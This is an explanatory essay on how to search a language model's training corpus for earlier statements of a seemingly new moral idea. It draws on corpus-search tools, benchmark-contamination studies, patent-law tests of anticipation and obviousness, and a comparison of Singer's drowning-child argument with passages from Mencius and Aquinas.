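# Searching AI Training Data for Earlier Statements of a Seemingly New Moral Idea

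## Why search a training corpus for a moral idea

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, called its training corpus, most of which was written by people. When a model produces a moral claim or argument that informed readers have never met, one way to find out where it came from is to search the corpus for an earlier statement, meaning a passage older than the model's output that expresses the same idea in any words or language. Finding one would show that the idea was there for the model to learn. If the search finds nothing, that is some reason to think the model produced the idea itself, though how strong a reason is disputed.

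The problem predates language models. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) described a program that learned a rule for a familiar medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again. Both options were scored on three duties (to respect the patient's autonomy, to prevent harm, and to do good), from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for a strong affirmation. For example, if a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, understanding that mild complications may follow, accepting the refusal scores +2, −1, −1 and trying again scores −1, +1, +1. Medical ethicists would accept this refusal. The scheme allows 18 such cases. From the ethicists' answers to four of them, the program derived the principle that a doctor should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if it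 involves any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This principle gave the right answer in the other fourteen cases. Anderson and Anderson believed that nobody had explicitly stated it before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments, but they did not report searching for earlier statements of it.

### Four senses of "new"

Calling an idea new may mean that it is new to the reader, has never been published, is absent from the model's training corpus, or appears there only as separate parts that the model combined.

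Novelty to the reader is the easiest of these to achieve. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had eleven models list the considerations that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and compared the lists with those of professional philosophers. Across 100 dilemmas, which they chose to favour the philosophers, they counted 5,748 items that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. One model's list included the journalist's lifelong fandom as a possible conflict of interest, and a suggestion to consult an editor. The philosopher's list had neither point, though both would be familiar in any newsroom. Experts leave out much of what they know, and there is more that they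 don't know, so even a good reader's surprise is weak evidence that an idea is new in any wider sense.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied much of the vocabulary for the other senses. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she distinguished ideas that are new to the person who produces them from ideas that no one has had before, and added that many creative ideas are unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones. For a language model, an idea that is absent from the training corpus is the nearest counterpart to one that is new to the person. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagined a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve. Shakespeare had the image first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative unless the adult talking with her had already introduced the key ideas. The same exception applies to models, because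 a user's prompt can contain most of an idea and a model with web access can look one up while it answers. Neither text belongs to the training corpus, so a searcher should read the whole conversation before turning to the corpus.

Historical novelty is harder to establish. Boden's definition includes the words "so far as we know", and she credits Shakespeare with the image only on the assumption that he did not borrow it from an earlier writer such as Petrarch.

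The refusal principle was certainly absent from the program's training data, which consisted of four scored cases, but it may not have been new to bioethics. Someone could have written it down in 1985, since its parts were already in print. The three duties came from a 1979 textbook by Beauchamp and Childress, and the greater weight on harm agrees with a remark by the philosopher W. D. Ross that causing harm is worse than failing to help.

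A corpus search directly tests only whether the training corpus contains a statement of the idea. It can show that the idea was already in the published record, if it finds a passage that a person published before the model's output, but it can't show that the idea was new to the record, because a journal, book or lecture that no training set included may contain it. To show that a model combined separate parts, a searcher has to find each part and fail to find the whole, and any doubt about whether the search missed the whole is also a doubt about the conclusion. To learn whether the idea is new to a reader, one can simply ask the reader.

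### Why the origin of an idea might matter

The philosopher David Enoch has pictured AI as a source of moral hypotheses. The ordinary tests of a moral hypothesis do not depend on who proposed it. One tries it on cases where one's judgment is firm, looks for counterexamples, and checks how it fits with other principles one accepts. The refusal principle passed such a test when it agreed with the ethicists in fourteen cases from which the program had not learned, and it would also have passed if someone had copied it from a textbook. A person who uses models this way, and wants only to know whether the principle is true, does not need to search the training corpus.

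If people hope that models will supply hypotheses nobody has considered, someone has to check whether they do. A model that reproduces the argument of a forgotten article is still useful, but for helping people find existing work. Finding the earlier statement can also save readers effort, because a published argument often has replies, and perhaps a retraction by its author, that they can start from instead of rediscovering.

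Where an idea came from also affects how strongly agreement among models supports it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog observed that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, and suggested looking for convergence across different AI systems as a sign that they are getting at the truth. But the writer also expects systems trained on human data to pick up many human intuitions, which could itself produce convergence. If three models all learned an idea from the same paragraph, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Finding that paragraph would remove much of the extra support that the agreement seemed to give the moral claim, though it would not refute the claim.

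### What a training corpus contains

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers measure corpora in tokens. Training usually has three stages: pretraining on a vast general collection of text, mid-training on a smaller selection, and post-training on examples and exercises that turn the model into an assistant. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, found that most text in open pretraining sets comes from Common Crawl, a repository of monthly web snapshots that holds about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of text. These sets often also include code, academic papers, books, news, online forums and encyclopedias. An earlier statement of a moral idea could therefore appear in a philosophy paper or in a forum comment that no philosopher has read.

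Modern pretraining sets are too large for anyone to read. By Liu's account, open ones typically contain between 3 and 15 trillion tokens. One example is Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it. They then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of selected material and, to teach them to handle long documents, on 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model. They released both the pool and the mix, and a searcher needs to know which one a tool covers, because a passage in the pool may never have reached the model. FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of web pages filtered for educational value, has 1.4 trillion tokens. For comparison, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha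 2*, list the Brown Corpus of 1967, which a linguist could read in full, at 1 million tokens and Gigaword, from 2011, at 4 billion.

Post-training datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens. SmolLM3, another open model, has 37.5 billion, against 8 trillion in the first stage of pretraining. Both totals are less than one percent of the pretraining data, but they are still worth searching. Zhu and Lazar cite earlier research suggesting that models acquire much of their factual knowledge in pretraining, while post-training shapes how they organise and use it. What a model says unprompted about a moral question plausibly depends on both.

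Some of the later data also come from other models. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, post-trained their reasoning model partly on synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning. A match in such text would show that the idea was in the corpus, but not that a person had published it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model learns partly from its own output. An idea can therefore enter training without appearing in any text the developer collected.

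Outsiders can't do this checking for most models. Liu distinguishes fully open models, whose developers release the training data, from open-weight models, whose developers release the model but not the data, and from proprietary models, which the public can use only through a website or a programming interface. The most advanced models are proprietary. A reader struck by something one of them wrote must either rely on the developer or search a substitute such as Common Crawl. The substitute is incomplete because AI companies reportedly run their own web crawlers and scan printed books.

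### The five steps of a search

A search consists of stating the idea, choosing queries, retrieving candidate passages, judging whether they match, and interpreting the result. Suppose someone today asked a language model about a patient who refuses treatment, and the model produced the refusal principle, but no reader recognised it.

The searchers would begin by writing down exactly what the idea is. "Doctors should sometimes press patients whose judgment is impaired" is too loose, and any large corpus will contain it many times. The principle requires some shortfall in autonomy, and then sets a low bar for harm and a high bar for lost benefit. If the searchers leave out the difference between the two bars, they will find earlier statements of some other idea. But if they insist on the program's own terms, they may find only the article that reported the principle. It is best to settle the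 wording before anyone has seen a result, because people who know the results may be tempted to adjust the idea so that it matches them or narrowly differs from them.

The next step is to write the queries, the strings or sentences entered into the search tool. A specialist might write "nonmaleficence", a doctor writing for colleagues might use "risk of injury" and "capacity to refuse", and a nurse on a forum might say that the man wasn't in his right mind. An author writing in German would use none of these phrases. Each query therefore covers only some of the places where the idea could appear.

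A search can match exact words or meaning. Exact-match search finds every place where a given string occurs in a corpus. Infini-gram and OLMoTrace, two tools that Liu helped build, do this across trillions of tokens. Embedding search represents each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, built so that passages similar in meaning have similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Yoneda and colleagues explain that exact-match search is exhaustive and accounts for word order but misses synonyms, while embedding search can find similar meanings but is neither exhaustive nor sensitive to word order.

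A search can be judged by its recall, the share of the relevant passages in the corpus that it finds, and its precision, the share of the passages it finds that are relevant. If a corpus holds ten statements of the refusal principle, and a search returns fifty passages, four of which state it, recall is 40 percent and precision is 8 percent. For someone who only wants to know whether an earlier statement exists, one true match is enough, so poor precision only adds reading time. Poor recall is more dangerous because it cannot be detected from the search results alone. Calculating it requires knowing how many statements the corpus contains, and that number is in doubt.

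Someone then has to read the candidates and decide which of them state the idea. At scale, this is often done by a judge model, a language model that decides whether two passages say the same thing. Zhu and Lazar combined a judge model with embeddings. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, one item on a philosopher's list was whether a small dormitory room was suitable and humane for such a dog, and one on a model's list was whether dormitory or campus life would suit the animal, given its needs. The cosine similarity of the two items was 0.882. In another dilemma, one item required the conclusion to follow visibly from the considerations before it, and the other required the response to weigh competing considerations and not merely list them. Their similarity was only 0.553, but the judge model still classified them as the same point or close to it, though a philosopher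 might well disagree. These items were single sentences about the same dilemma, whereas in a corpus the matching sentence may be in the middle of a long document about something else.

Some possible earlier statements of the refusal principle will be hard to classify. Ross's remark about harm is part of the idea, and a searcher should record it as a part. The discussion by Buchanan and Brock, from which Anderson and Anderson took their correct answers, is harder to classify. According to Anderson and Anderson, its verdicts fit the principle, but nobody had put the principle into words. A retrieval tool cannot decide whether a set of verdicts counts as a statement of the rule behind them, because that is a question about the idea itself.

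If the search finds the 2009 article, then the idea was in the corpus and people had already published it. The model still may not have drawn on the article. It may retain nothing from a page it processed once among trillions of tokens, and it might have derived the principle from Ross and a few textbook cases. If the search finds nothing, either the corpus lacks the idea or the searchers missed it. Searchers miss things often enough that an empty result does not prove that the idea is absent.

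## Three views of what a search can show

People who search text for earlier versions of an idea disagree about what the result can show. Some think a good enough search can support the conclusion that an idea is new. Others think a search can prove that an idea is old but never that it is new, and still others think even finding an earlier statement settles little. Almost all of them were studying the wording of fiction, research proposals, mathematical proofs or the test questions developers use to grade models, rather than moral ideas, so applying their views to ethics takes an inference.

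### A good enough search can support a finding of novelty

The case begins by narrowing the question from whether anyone has ever had the idea to whether a particular, finite collection of text contains it. A computer can check this for exact wording. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill and Elazar, 2024) measured what share of the n-grams in a model's output (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) appear nowhere in its training data. The tool it used covers the whole corpus, so a count of zero means that the string is absent. The models' text was less novel than human text for runs longer than four tokens and more novel for shorter runs.

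The same idea can be expressed in completely different words, so a measure of novelty needs a looser test than an exact match. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) takes a step in that direction with its Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text one could assemble from snippets already on the web. For a given minimum length, say five words, a word counts as unique if no run of five or more words containing it occurs in a reference corpus. If the corpus contains the first five words of a ten-word sentence and no other five-word run from it, half the sentence is unique. The index adds up these shares for minimum lengths of five, six, seven and so on. In one version, a close paraphrase also counts as a match.

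Lu and colleagues compared passages from published novels with the output of ChatGPT and other models of that period, using 900 million web documents as the reference. The novelists scored 52.2 percent higher than the models when only verbatim matches counted, and 102.5 percent higher when paraphrases counted too. Some of the models' longer phrases had looked unique only because the web contained them in slightly different words. This is a reason to hope that better search will yield better verdicts, though a paraphrased phrase is much smaller than a moral argument spread over a page.

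Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, suggest using their exact-match tool on apparently creative expressions. They grant that models can piece expressions together in new ways, but add that "seemingly novel expressions may not be truly new". In their example, a model's story in the style of Tolkien contains the words "I'm going on an adventure", which also occur in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* went further, saying that the tool lets readers determine whether a response comes from memorised knowledge, creative combination or hallucination. The developers claim less. Hanna Hajishirzi of the Allen Institute for AI told GeekWire that connecting an output with matching training text makes intuitive sense, but that scientifically her team would not call the text the output's cause.

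Builders of automated novelty checks apply the same approach to ideas. For instance, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a proposal that copies a published paper, removes that paper from a fixed pool of earlier work, and then treats the proposal as novel "relative to the pool". A check can be right or wrong about novelty defined this way. A fully open model's training corpus is such a pool.

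Two AI research tools suggest what a "good enough" search might require. The literature agent in *pAI/MSc* (2026) treats the central claim as already known and tries to "kill the novelty claim". It then rates the claim as open, partly known, known, or known in an equivalent form. This is a harder test than a search that doesn't try to disprove novelty. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) has a judge model grade both how novel the idea is and how well the search covered the literature. If the judge finds no sufficiently relevant papers, it must record the coverage as low. This rule is sensible because finding related papers shows that the queries were reaching the right literature. If a search for the refusal principle returned thirty articles on when doctors may press a reluctant patient, and none of them set a low bar for harm and a high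 one for lost benefit, that would be better evidence of newness than a search that returned nothing.

The weak point is judging whether an idea is new. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas whose novelty human experts had rated. The models gave reasons that closely resembled the experts' reasons, but their verdicts differed significantly from the experts'. A model's convincing explanation of why an idea is new is therefore poor evidence of the idea's novelty.

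### A search can refute novelty but never establish it

A searcher can prove that an idea is old by finding one earlier passage that states it. Proving that it is new would require ruling out every passage in every possible wording, and no tool can search by meaning that thoroughly. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) sorted an AI system's solutions to open problems into new and already published, and called their own sorting "at best, an upper bound on novelty". More searching can reveal that a solution counted as new was already published, but it will rarely show the reverse. The same should hold for moral ideas, perhaps more strongly, since people also voice them in sermons, classrooms and family arguments that leave no text to search.

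Researchers who study benchmark contamination check whether a model's training data include the questions used to test it, or their equivalents. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the Olmo 3 training data for semantic duplicates of programming problems, meaning passages with the same content in different wording. They found duplicates for 28.4 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, when they counted only the passage closest to each problem, and for 75.9 percent when they counted the hundred closest passages in each training dataset.

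They report even the higher figure as a lower bound, because they searched only a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data and did not look past the hundredth match. Their judge model also missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in one class that they had labelled as duplicates. A searcher who stopped at the closest passage would have declared 71.6 percent of the problems free of duplicates, and would have been wrong about two-thirds of those. We can learn little about ethics from the percentages themselves, because many people post solutions to the same programming exercises, while a moral idea may have been written down only once. But there is no obvious reason why reading further should stop turning up matches when the subject is moral.

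Some builders of novelty checks accept this limit. In *OpenNovelty*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that compares a submitted research paper's claims with earlier papers, which they ran on more than 500 submissions to ICLR, an AI conference. The system never labels a claim "novel". It judges only whether each earlier paper can refute the claim's novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear. Zhang and colleagues tell users that "cannot refute" describes what the system found within its search scope and is not "definitive confirmation of novelty".

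That category includes partial overlaps and any refutation that the system cannot support with verified quotations from both papers, as well as cases where it found no overlap. The system also compares the idea with relatively few papers. In the worked example, the queries returned 2,328 results, which filters cut to 73 papers. If the filters remove the relevant paper, no later step can recover it.

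Still, "never" may be too strong, since people often conclude that something is absent without examining every place it could be. Those who think a search can support novelty mostly want good evidence, not certainty. How good the evidence can be depends on what one is looking for. It is much easier to establish that a room contains no piano than that it contains no contact lens. A moral idea is more like the lens, because it might take up only half a sentence and be expressed in anyone's vocabulary.

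### An earlier wording settles little

A large enough body of text contains something similar to almost anything. If a model writes a story around the sentence "I'm going on an adventure", we can find earlier uses of that sentence, but we learn almost nothing about the story from them.

Measures of meaning have a similar problem. When Zhu and Lazar compared models' moral considerations with philosophers', they treated a cosine similarity above 0.70 as a first sign that two items covered the same thing. They warned that embedding models are not sensitive to normative content, so two items above the threshold can differ in detail and two below it can express the same concern. In ethics, such a detail may be the whole idea. For example, one rule might tell doctors to challenge an impaired refusal if it risks any harm, and another to do so only if it risks severe harm. The two rules share nearly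 all their words but lead to opposite advice about a patient who faces a mild complication.

Scholars of intellectual history such as Quentin Skinner, Georges Canguilhem and Robert Merton have warned against looking for precursors, because a reader who already knows the later idea can see it in an author who meant something else. They were writing about human authors, but someone comparing a model's output with a passage from the corpus can make the same mistake.

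A separate argument is that a text's newness is a poor guide to its worth. The best data come from fiction. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read passages by *New Yorker* authors and by language models. The writers marked whether each expression made sense on its own, fitted its context, and was unusual or original, and an expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The researchers also measured how unfamiliar each expression's wording was relative to the models' training corpora. In the quarter of expressions with the most unfamiliar wording, about 91 percent of the ratings were not "creative". About a quarter of the expressions that writers called creative had more familiar wording than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here".

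Unfamiliar wording was still some sign of creativity, since an increase of one standard deviation in unfamiliarity roughly doubled the odds of a creative rating. The readers were also judging phrases in stories, not whether claims were true. The study supports the view to the extent that it shows that a corpus measure and a good reader's judgment can disagree in both directions.

Mathematical ideas offer a parallel. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on unsolved problems, notes that a model cannot solve such a problem by reciting a published answer. But the solution may still contain no significant new idea, because even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change in known methods that everyone had missed. So a solution can be absent from the record and still not be much of a discovery. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues caution that a paper may still have merit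 when their system finds earlier work that undercuts its claim to novelty. The separation between novelty and merit is sharper for moral claims, since someone who uses AI as Enoch imagines can test a borrowed hypothesis just as well as a new one.

This argument is persuasive about whether a moral claim is true, but much less so about whether models can originate moral ideas or how much their agreement is worth. Resemblances are also easy to find only when the idea is vague. If a passage from 1985 contained the same two different standards as the refusal principle, the match would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

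### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same idea, what share of earlier statements a search finds, and how strongly an empty result suggests that the idea is new.

Two people can agree about what every text says and still disagree about whether an idea is new, if they have different standards for sameness. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training passage as a duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the problem in the passage is enough to solve the test problem, so a more general problem with the same method also counts. In ethics, that standard could make an early statement of utilitarianism count as the earlier statement of nearly every conclusion that anyone later drew from it. But under a very strict standard, a model could change one qualifying clause in a published argument and the result would count as original.

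How much a search finds can be measured, but Zhang and colleagues do not yet have the list of known earlier work they need to test their own system. They plan to build one from peer reviews in which referees named papers that undercut a submission's claims. A similar list for moral ideas is conceivable, since philosophy referees also point authors to earlier work, but journals seldom publish the reports. A careful search that found nothing would be substantial evidence that an idea is new if such a test had shown high recall, but very little evidence if it had shown low recall.

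How much an empty result should count also depends on which mistake is worse. Zhang and colleagues have their system withhold any refutation it cannot document, because they think wrongly denying an author's originality does more harm than missing a precedent. *pAI/MSc* takes the opposite presumption because its designers worry about automated research that confidently presents established results as new. A company announcing that its model has made a moral discovery should probably face the sceptical presumption, while a student accused of copying an argument should get the lenient one.

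## When two texts state the same moral idea

Patent examiners regularly decide whether an old document already describes a new invention, even when its author used different words and was working on a different problem. They first look for a single document that describes the whole invention. If the invention combines familiar parts, they also judge whether combining them took more than ordinary skill. A searcher can adapt both tests to moral ideas, though imperfectly.

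### Anticipation and obviousness

Patent lawyers use the term prior art for everything that was public before the application and bears on whether the invention is new. A document in the prior art anticipates an invention if it describes all of it, and the applicant then gets no patent. The USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, requires a single document to disclose every element of the claim (the sentence that defines what the applicant wants to own), arranged as in the claim, and to give a skilled reader enough information to make the invention. The elements need not appear under the same names, according to BlueIron IP, a consultancy that reproduces another part of the manual.

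A document can also disclose an element without mentioning it. *Implicit features or well-known equivalents*, in the European Patent Office (EPO) guidelines, gives the example of a document in which rubber is clearly used for its elasticity, which discloses the use of an elastic material even if the word "elastic" never appears. But the test covers only what a reader can derive "directly and unambiguously" from the document, so a well-known substitute that the document leaves out does not count. Under the EPO's *State of the art under Art. 54(2)*, an examiner testing novelty may not combine even two separate versions of a device from the same document unless the document suggests doing so. Both passages come from the April 2025 edition of the guidelines, which a new edition replaced on 1 April 2026, as the EPO's *Notice from the European Patent Office dated 2 December 2025* (2026) announced.

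Patent examiners may use a second document to understand the first. In a training example from the USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018), a claim required enough of the drug indomethacin to block the body's production of prostaglandins. One earlier document described using the drug to reduce inflammation, and a second showed that the drug does this by blocking prostaglandins. The first document anticipated the claim on its own, because the second only explained what the first already involved and added no element.

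Under section 103 of the US patent statute, an invention that no single document anticipates still cannot be patented if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) describe this person as hypothetical and presume that he or she knows all the relevant earlier work. Examiners may combine documents when they apply this test.

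The leading US case, *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007; opinion reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization), was about an accelerator pedal. Steven Engelgau had patented a pedal that drivers could move closer or further away, with an electronic sensor at a fixed pivot. Asano's earlier patent described everything in the disputed claim except the sensor. Other patents described sensors, and in one of them, Smith explained that a sensor should sit on a fixed part of the pedal assembly so that its wires would not chafe. The patent office had granted Engelgau's patent without seeing Asano's. The Supreme Court held that a pedal designer of ordinary skill would have seen the benefit of adding a sensor to Asano's pedal and would have known where to put it, so the claim was invalid.

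The Court also warned that an invention is not obvious merely because each of its elements was known separately, since nearly every invention is made of things that were already known. It can be important to identify a reason that would have led someone to combine them. And people who have seen the finished invention are tempted to read it back into the older documents.

A passage in the corpus that states the whole idea is like an anticipation in patent law. If the corpus contains only the parts, the relevant test is obviousness, which requires a reason to combine them. That requirement is especially useful here because a language model's prompt often contains the reason. If a user asks what our duty to a drowning child implies about famine, the user has already done most of the combining.

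### A claim chart for moral ideas

Patent lawyers often set out the comparison in a claim chart, a table that lists each element of the claim beside the passage in the earlier document that discloses it. If any element has no such passage, the document does not anticipate the claim.

We can divide a moral idea into four elements: the principle, the beings it covers, the reason given for it, and the conclusion about what someone should do. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Two people may both condemn cruelty but disagree about whether the principle covers fish. Or they may agree that cruelty to dogs is wrong, one because dogs suffer and the other, like Kant, because it makes people crueller to one another. They will nearly always give the same advice, but they hold different ideas and would disagree about a man who could hurt dogs without becoming crueller to people.

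A searcher should fill in a row by quoting a passage. A commentary or dictionary can help show what an old word meant, as the second document did for indomethacin, but it can't supply a premise that the passage lacks.

For the principle about when doctors should challenge a patient's refusal, Ross's remark about harm fills only part of the row for the reason. Buchanan and Brock's verdicts are harder to place because they fit the principle without stating it. The European standard suggests leaving the row for the principle empty, because a reader cannot derive the principle unambiguously from the verdicts. Anyone who reads about rubber stretching can tell that the material is elastic, but several different rules can usually produce the same handful of verdicts. The verdicts still made the principle easier to find, which matters for whether it was obvious.

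### The child at the well and the child in the pond

The *Mencius* records the teaching of Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. In chapter 2A6, he says that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not in order to win over the parents or gain a good name among neighbours and friends. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 9 of This Is the Way* gives the passage in Chinese and English.

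Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food, and published it in 1972. The full text is in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He says he ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death. He then argues that people in rich countries are in the same position towards people starving far away.

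A search for earlier versions of Singer's scene could easily lead to Mencius. The chart below compares the ideas and adds a passage from Thomas Aquinas that Singer quotes.

| Element | Singer (1972) | Mencius, 2A6 | Aquinas, as quoted by Singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | We ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance | All people have a heart that cannot bear the suffering of others | Property must not stand in the way of meeting human needs |
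| Beings covered | Anyone we can help, at any distance | The child in view and, through good government, the ruler's people | The poor |
| Reason | Suffering and death from want are bad, and distance makes no moral difference | Anyone would feel alarm at the sight of the child, with nothing to gain from it | Providence supplies material goods to satisfy human needs |
| Conclusion for action | Give to famine relief, as a duty and not as charity | Develop this compassion, and govern by it | Give the poor what one has in superabundance, because one owes it to them |

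Mencius does not anticipate Singer, because his principle describes what people feel, while Singer's is about what they should do. Deriving one from the other requires an added premise. *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, observes that the two put the image of a child in danger to nearly opposite uses. Mencius uses our alarm at the child's danger to reassure us that our natural inclinations are good, while Singer uses our readiness to save a nearby child to argue that something is badly wrong with how we normally live.

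The two texts are closest in the row for the beings covered, but how close depends on the translation. Mencius says that the ancient kings had this compassion and governed by it. In the English version from Warp, Weft, and Way, a ruler who does the same can bring order to "the whole world". In Wabash Center's *The Child in the Well*, he can govern "the realm". In both translations, the ruler carries compassion to distant people, and a private person with money to spare has no special part in it. Everyone has the feeling, though, and *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6*, also from Warp, Weft, and Way, explains that anyone can "expand and fill out" the heart behind it and so become benevolent.

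Even the scenes are less alike than they seem. The Chinese text of the well passage mentions the feeling but no rescue. *Of One Mind or Two* (Lai, 2008) describes a natural urge to run and save the child, and some English translations add that the onlooker would act. A searcher who used one of those translations would wrongly attribute that action to the original. The onlooker at the well also has nothing to lose, whereas the muddy clothes are essential to Singer's argument, because his principle compares what the rescuer gives up with the harm prevented.

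Other chapters of the *Mencius* come closer to Singer's question. In 4A17, which Lai sets against the well passage, a questioner asks whether a man may take his drowning sister-in-law by the hand when ritual forbids men and women to touch. Mencius answers that only a wolf would let her drown. The questioner then asks why Mencius does not rescue the whole world, since it too is drowning. Mencius replies that one saves a sister-in-law with one's hand and the world with the Way, meaning moral teaching and good government. This exchange includes a drowning, a duty, a sacrifice by the rescuer, and a step from one victim to everyone. But Singer's argument depends on treating the two rescues alike, which Mencius refuses to do.

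Mencius uses the infant and the well again in 3A5, where he is arguing with a follower of Mozi, who taught that we should care for everyone equally. On a common reading, Mencius accepts that any infant in danger would move us, but denies that people love a neighbour's baby as much as their brother's child. So the Mohists are better candidates than Mencius for an ancient Chinese source of Singer's impartiality.

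Singer quoted Aquinas to show that his conclusion "would not have seemed so extraordinary at other times and in other places". The quotation doesn't mention a drowning child, but it matches Singer's conclusion much better than Mencius does, because it treats giving as paying a debt. How well it matches depends on which version of Singer's principle one uses. The moderate version requires people to give up only what has no moral significance, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed, and this is close to what Aquinas calls superabundance. The strong version, which Singer preferred, requires them to keep giving until giving more would cause themselves or their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. That would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees, which the quotation does not require.

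A search for the image therefore finds Mencius, and a search for the conclusion finds Aquinas. Searchers should write separate queries for each row of the chart, and at least some of those queries should leave out the image.

Singer's argument was probably not obvious when he made it, though it looks easy now, partly because so many people have read it. He thought nearly everyone already accepted its premises, and the famine gave philosophers a reason to put them together. But by his own account its conclusion contradicted his society's moral standards, and most philosophers who read the same newspapers did not draw it.

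The answer might be different for a language model. The EPO's *Combination of documents* reports that European appeal boards do not think it obvious to combine a recent document with an isolated, very old one that started no trend and ran counter to the current trend. The *Mencius* was hardly isolated in China, but Love of All Wisdom notes that a Western philosopher in the early 1970s would rarely have thought of studying Chinese philosophy. A modern training corpus is likely to contain both traditions. The legal presumption that the skilled person knows all the earlier work is somewhat less of a fiction for models than for human philosophers, so a combination that would have been remarkable in 1971 may be ordinary for a model.

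None of this shows where Singer got the scene. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Moral thought experiments and the shallow pond*, he has said that the lake at Worcester College, Oxford, may have triggered it.

### The historians' objections

Many historians of ideas would distrust this exercise. In a 1969 essay, "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas", Quentin Skinner discussed Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who contrasted a ruler's executive role with the people's role as lawmaker. Modern scholars had argued about whether Marsilius held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the question made no sense, because Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a doctrine that, by the usual account, began to take shape some two centuries after he died. More generally, Skinner held that we should not say people meant something if they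 could never have accepted it as a description of what they meant. Mencius argued against equal love for everyone, so he would hardly have accepted Singer's principle as a description of his own view.

The sociologist Robert Merton used the word adumbrationism for the determined hunt for earlier versions of every new idea. He accepted that real rediscoveries happen, and he distinguished three degrees of resemblance. In the closest, the earlier and later statements are equivalent. In an anticipation, they overlap but their authors draw different implications, so Merton used the word more loosely than patent lawyers do. In an adumbration, the earlier author only vaguely approaches the idea and follows up almost none of its consequences. By these standards, Aquinas anticipated Singer's conclusion, and the well passage is at most an adumbration of Singer's argument.

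Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher and historian of science, objected to the idea of a precursor. We call someone a precursor when we think they went partway through a line of inquiry that someone else finished, and Canguilhem wanted historians to check first that both were pursuing the same one. Calling someone a precursor assumes that an idea can move from one intellectual setting to another without changing. Mencius was arguing about human nature and how kings should rule, while Singer wanted to redraw the line between duty and charity. A chart with a row for each element of the idea makes it easier to notice when two ideas have been wrongly matched, but it doesn't prevent the mistake, because a generous reader can find something to put in every row.

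### What a model could learn from the passage

One can reply that these objections apply to writing history, whereas a corpus search is meant to find out what a model could have learned from a passage. A model trains on the words, whatever their author meant by them. Spiesberger and colleagues' standard for duplicate programming problems rests on a similar idea.

The pedal case supports this reply. An appeals court had discounted Asano's patent because he had designed his pedal to solve a different problem, keeping the force needed to press it the same in every position. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court called that a mistake because Asano's pedal had the fixed pivot a designer would need, whatever his purpose.

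Singer's own essay contains an even clearer case. He sets out an argument that he need give no more than £5, because £5 from everyone in his circumstances would be enough to look after the refugees. He rejects it because not everyone will give £5. A model could still learn the argument from his essay, and if it later offered the argument as its own, Singer's page would count as an earlier statement even though he thought the argument was wrong. The reply is therefore right that an author need not have believed the idea or written the passage to promote it.

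It does less to answer the charge of hindsight. Skinner's complaint was partly that scholars found a doctrine in words that did not contain it. A model trained on the well passage can learn only from what the passage contains, not from a modern reader's ability to see Singer in it. A searcher could check for hindsight by giving the passage to people who have not seen the model's output and asking them to write down what the passage claims and recommends. Most would probably write that human beings are naturally compassionate, and few would write that people owe most of their income to strangers.

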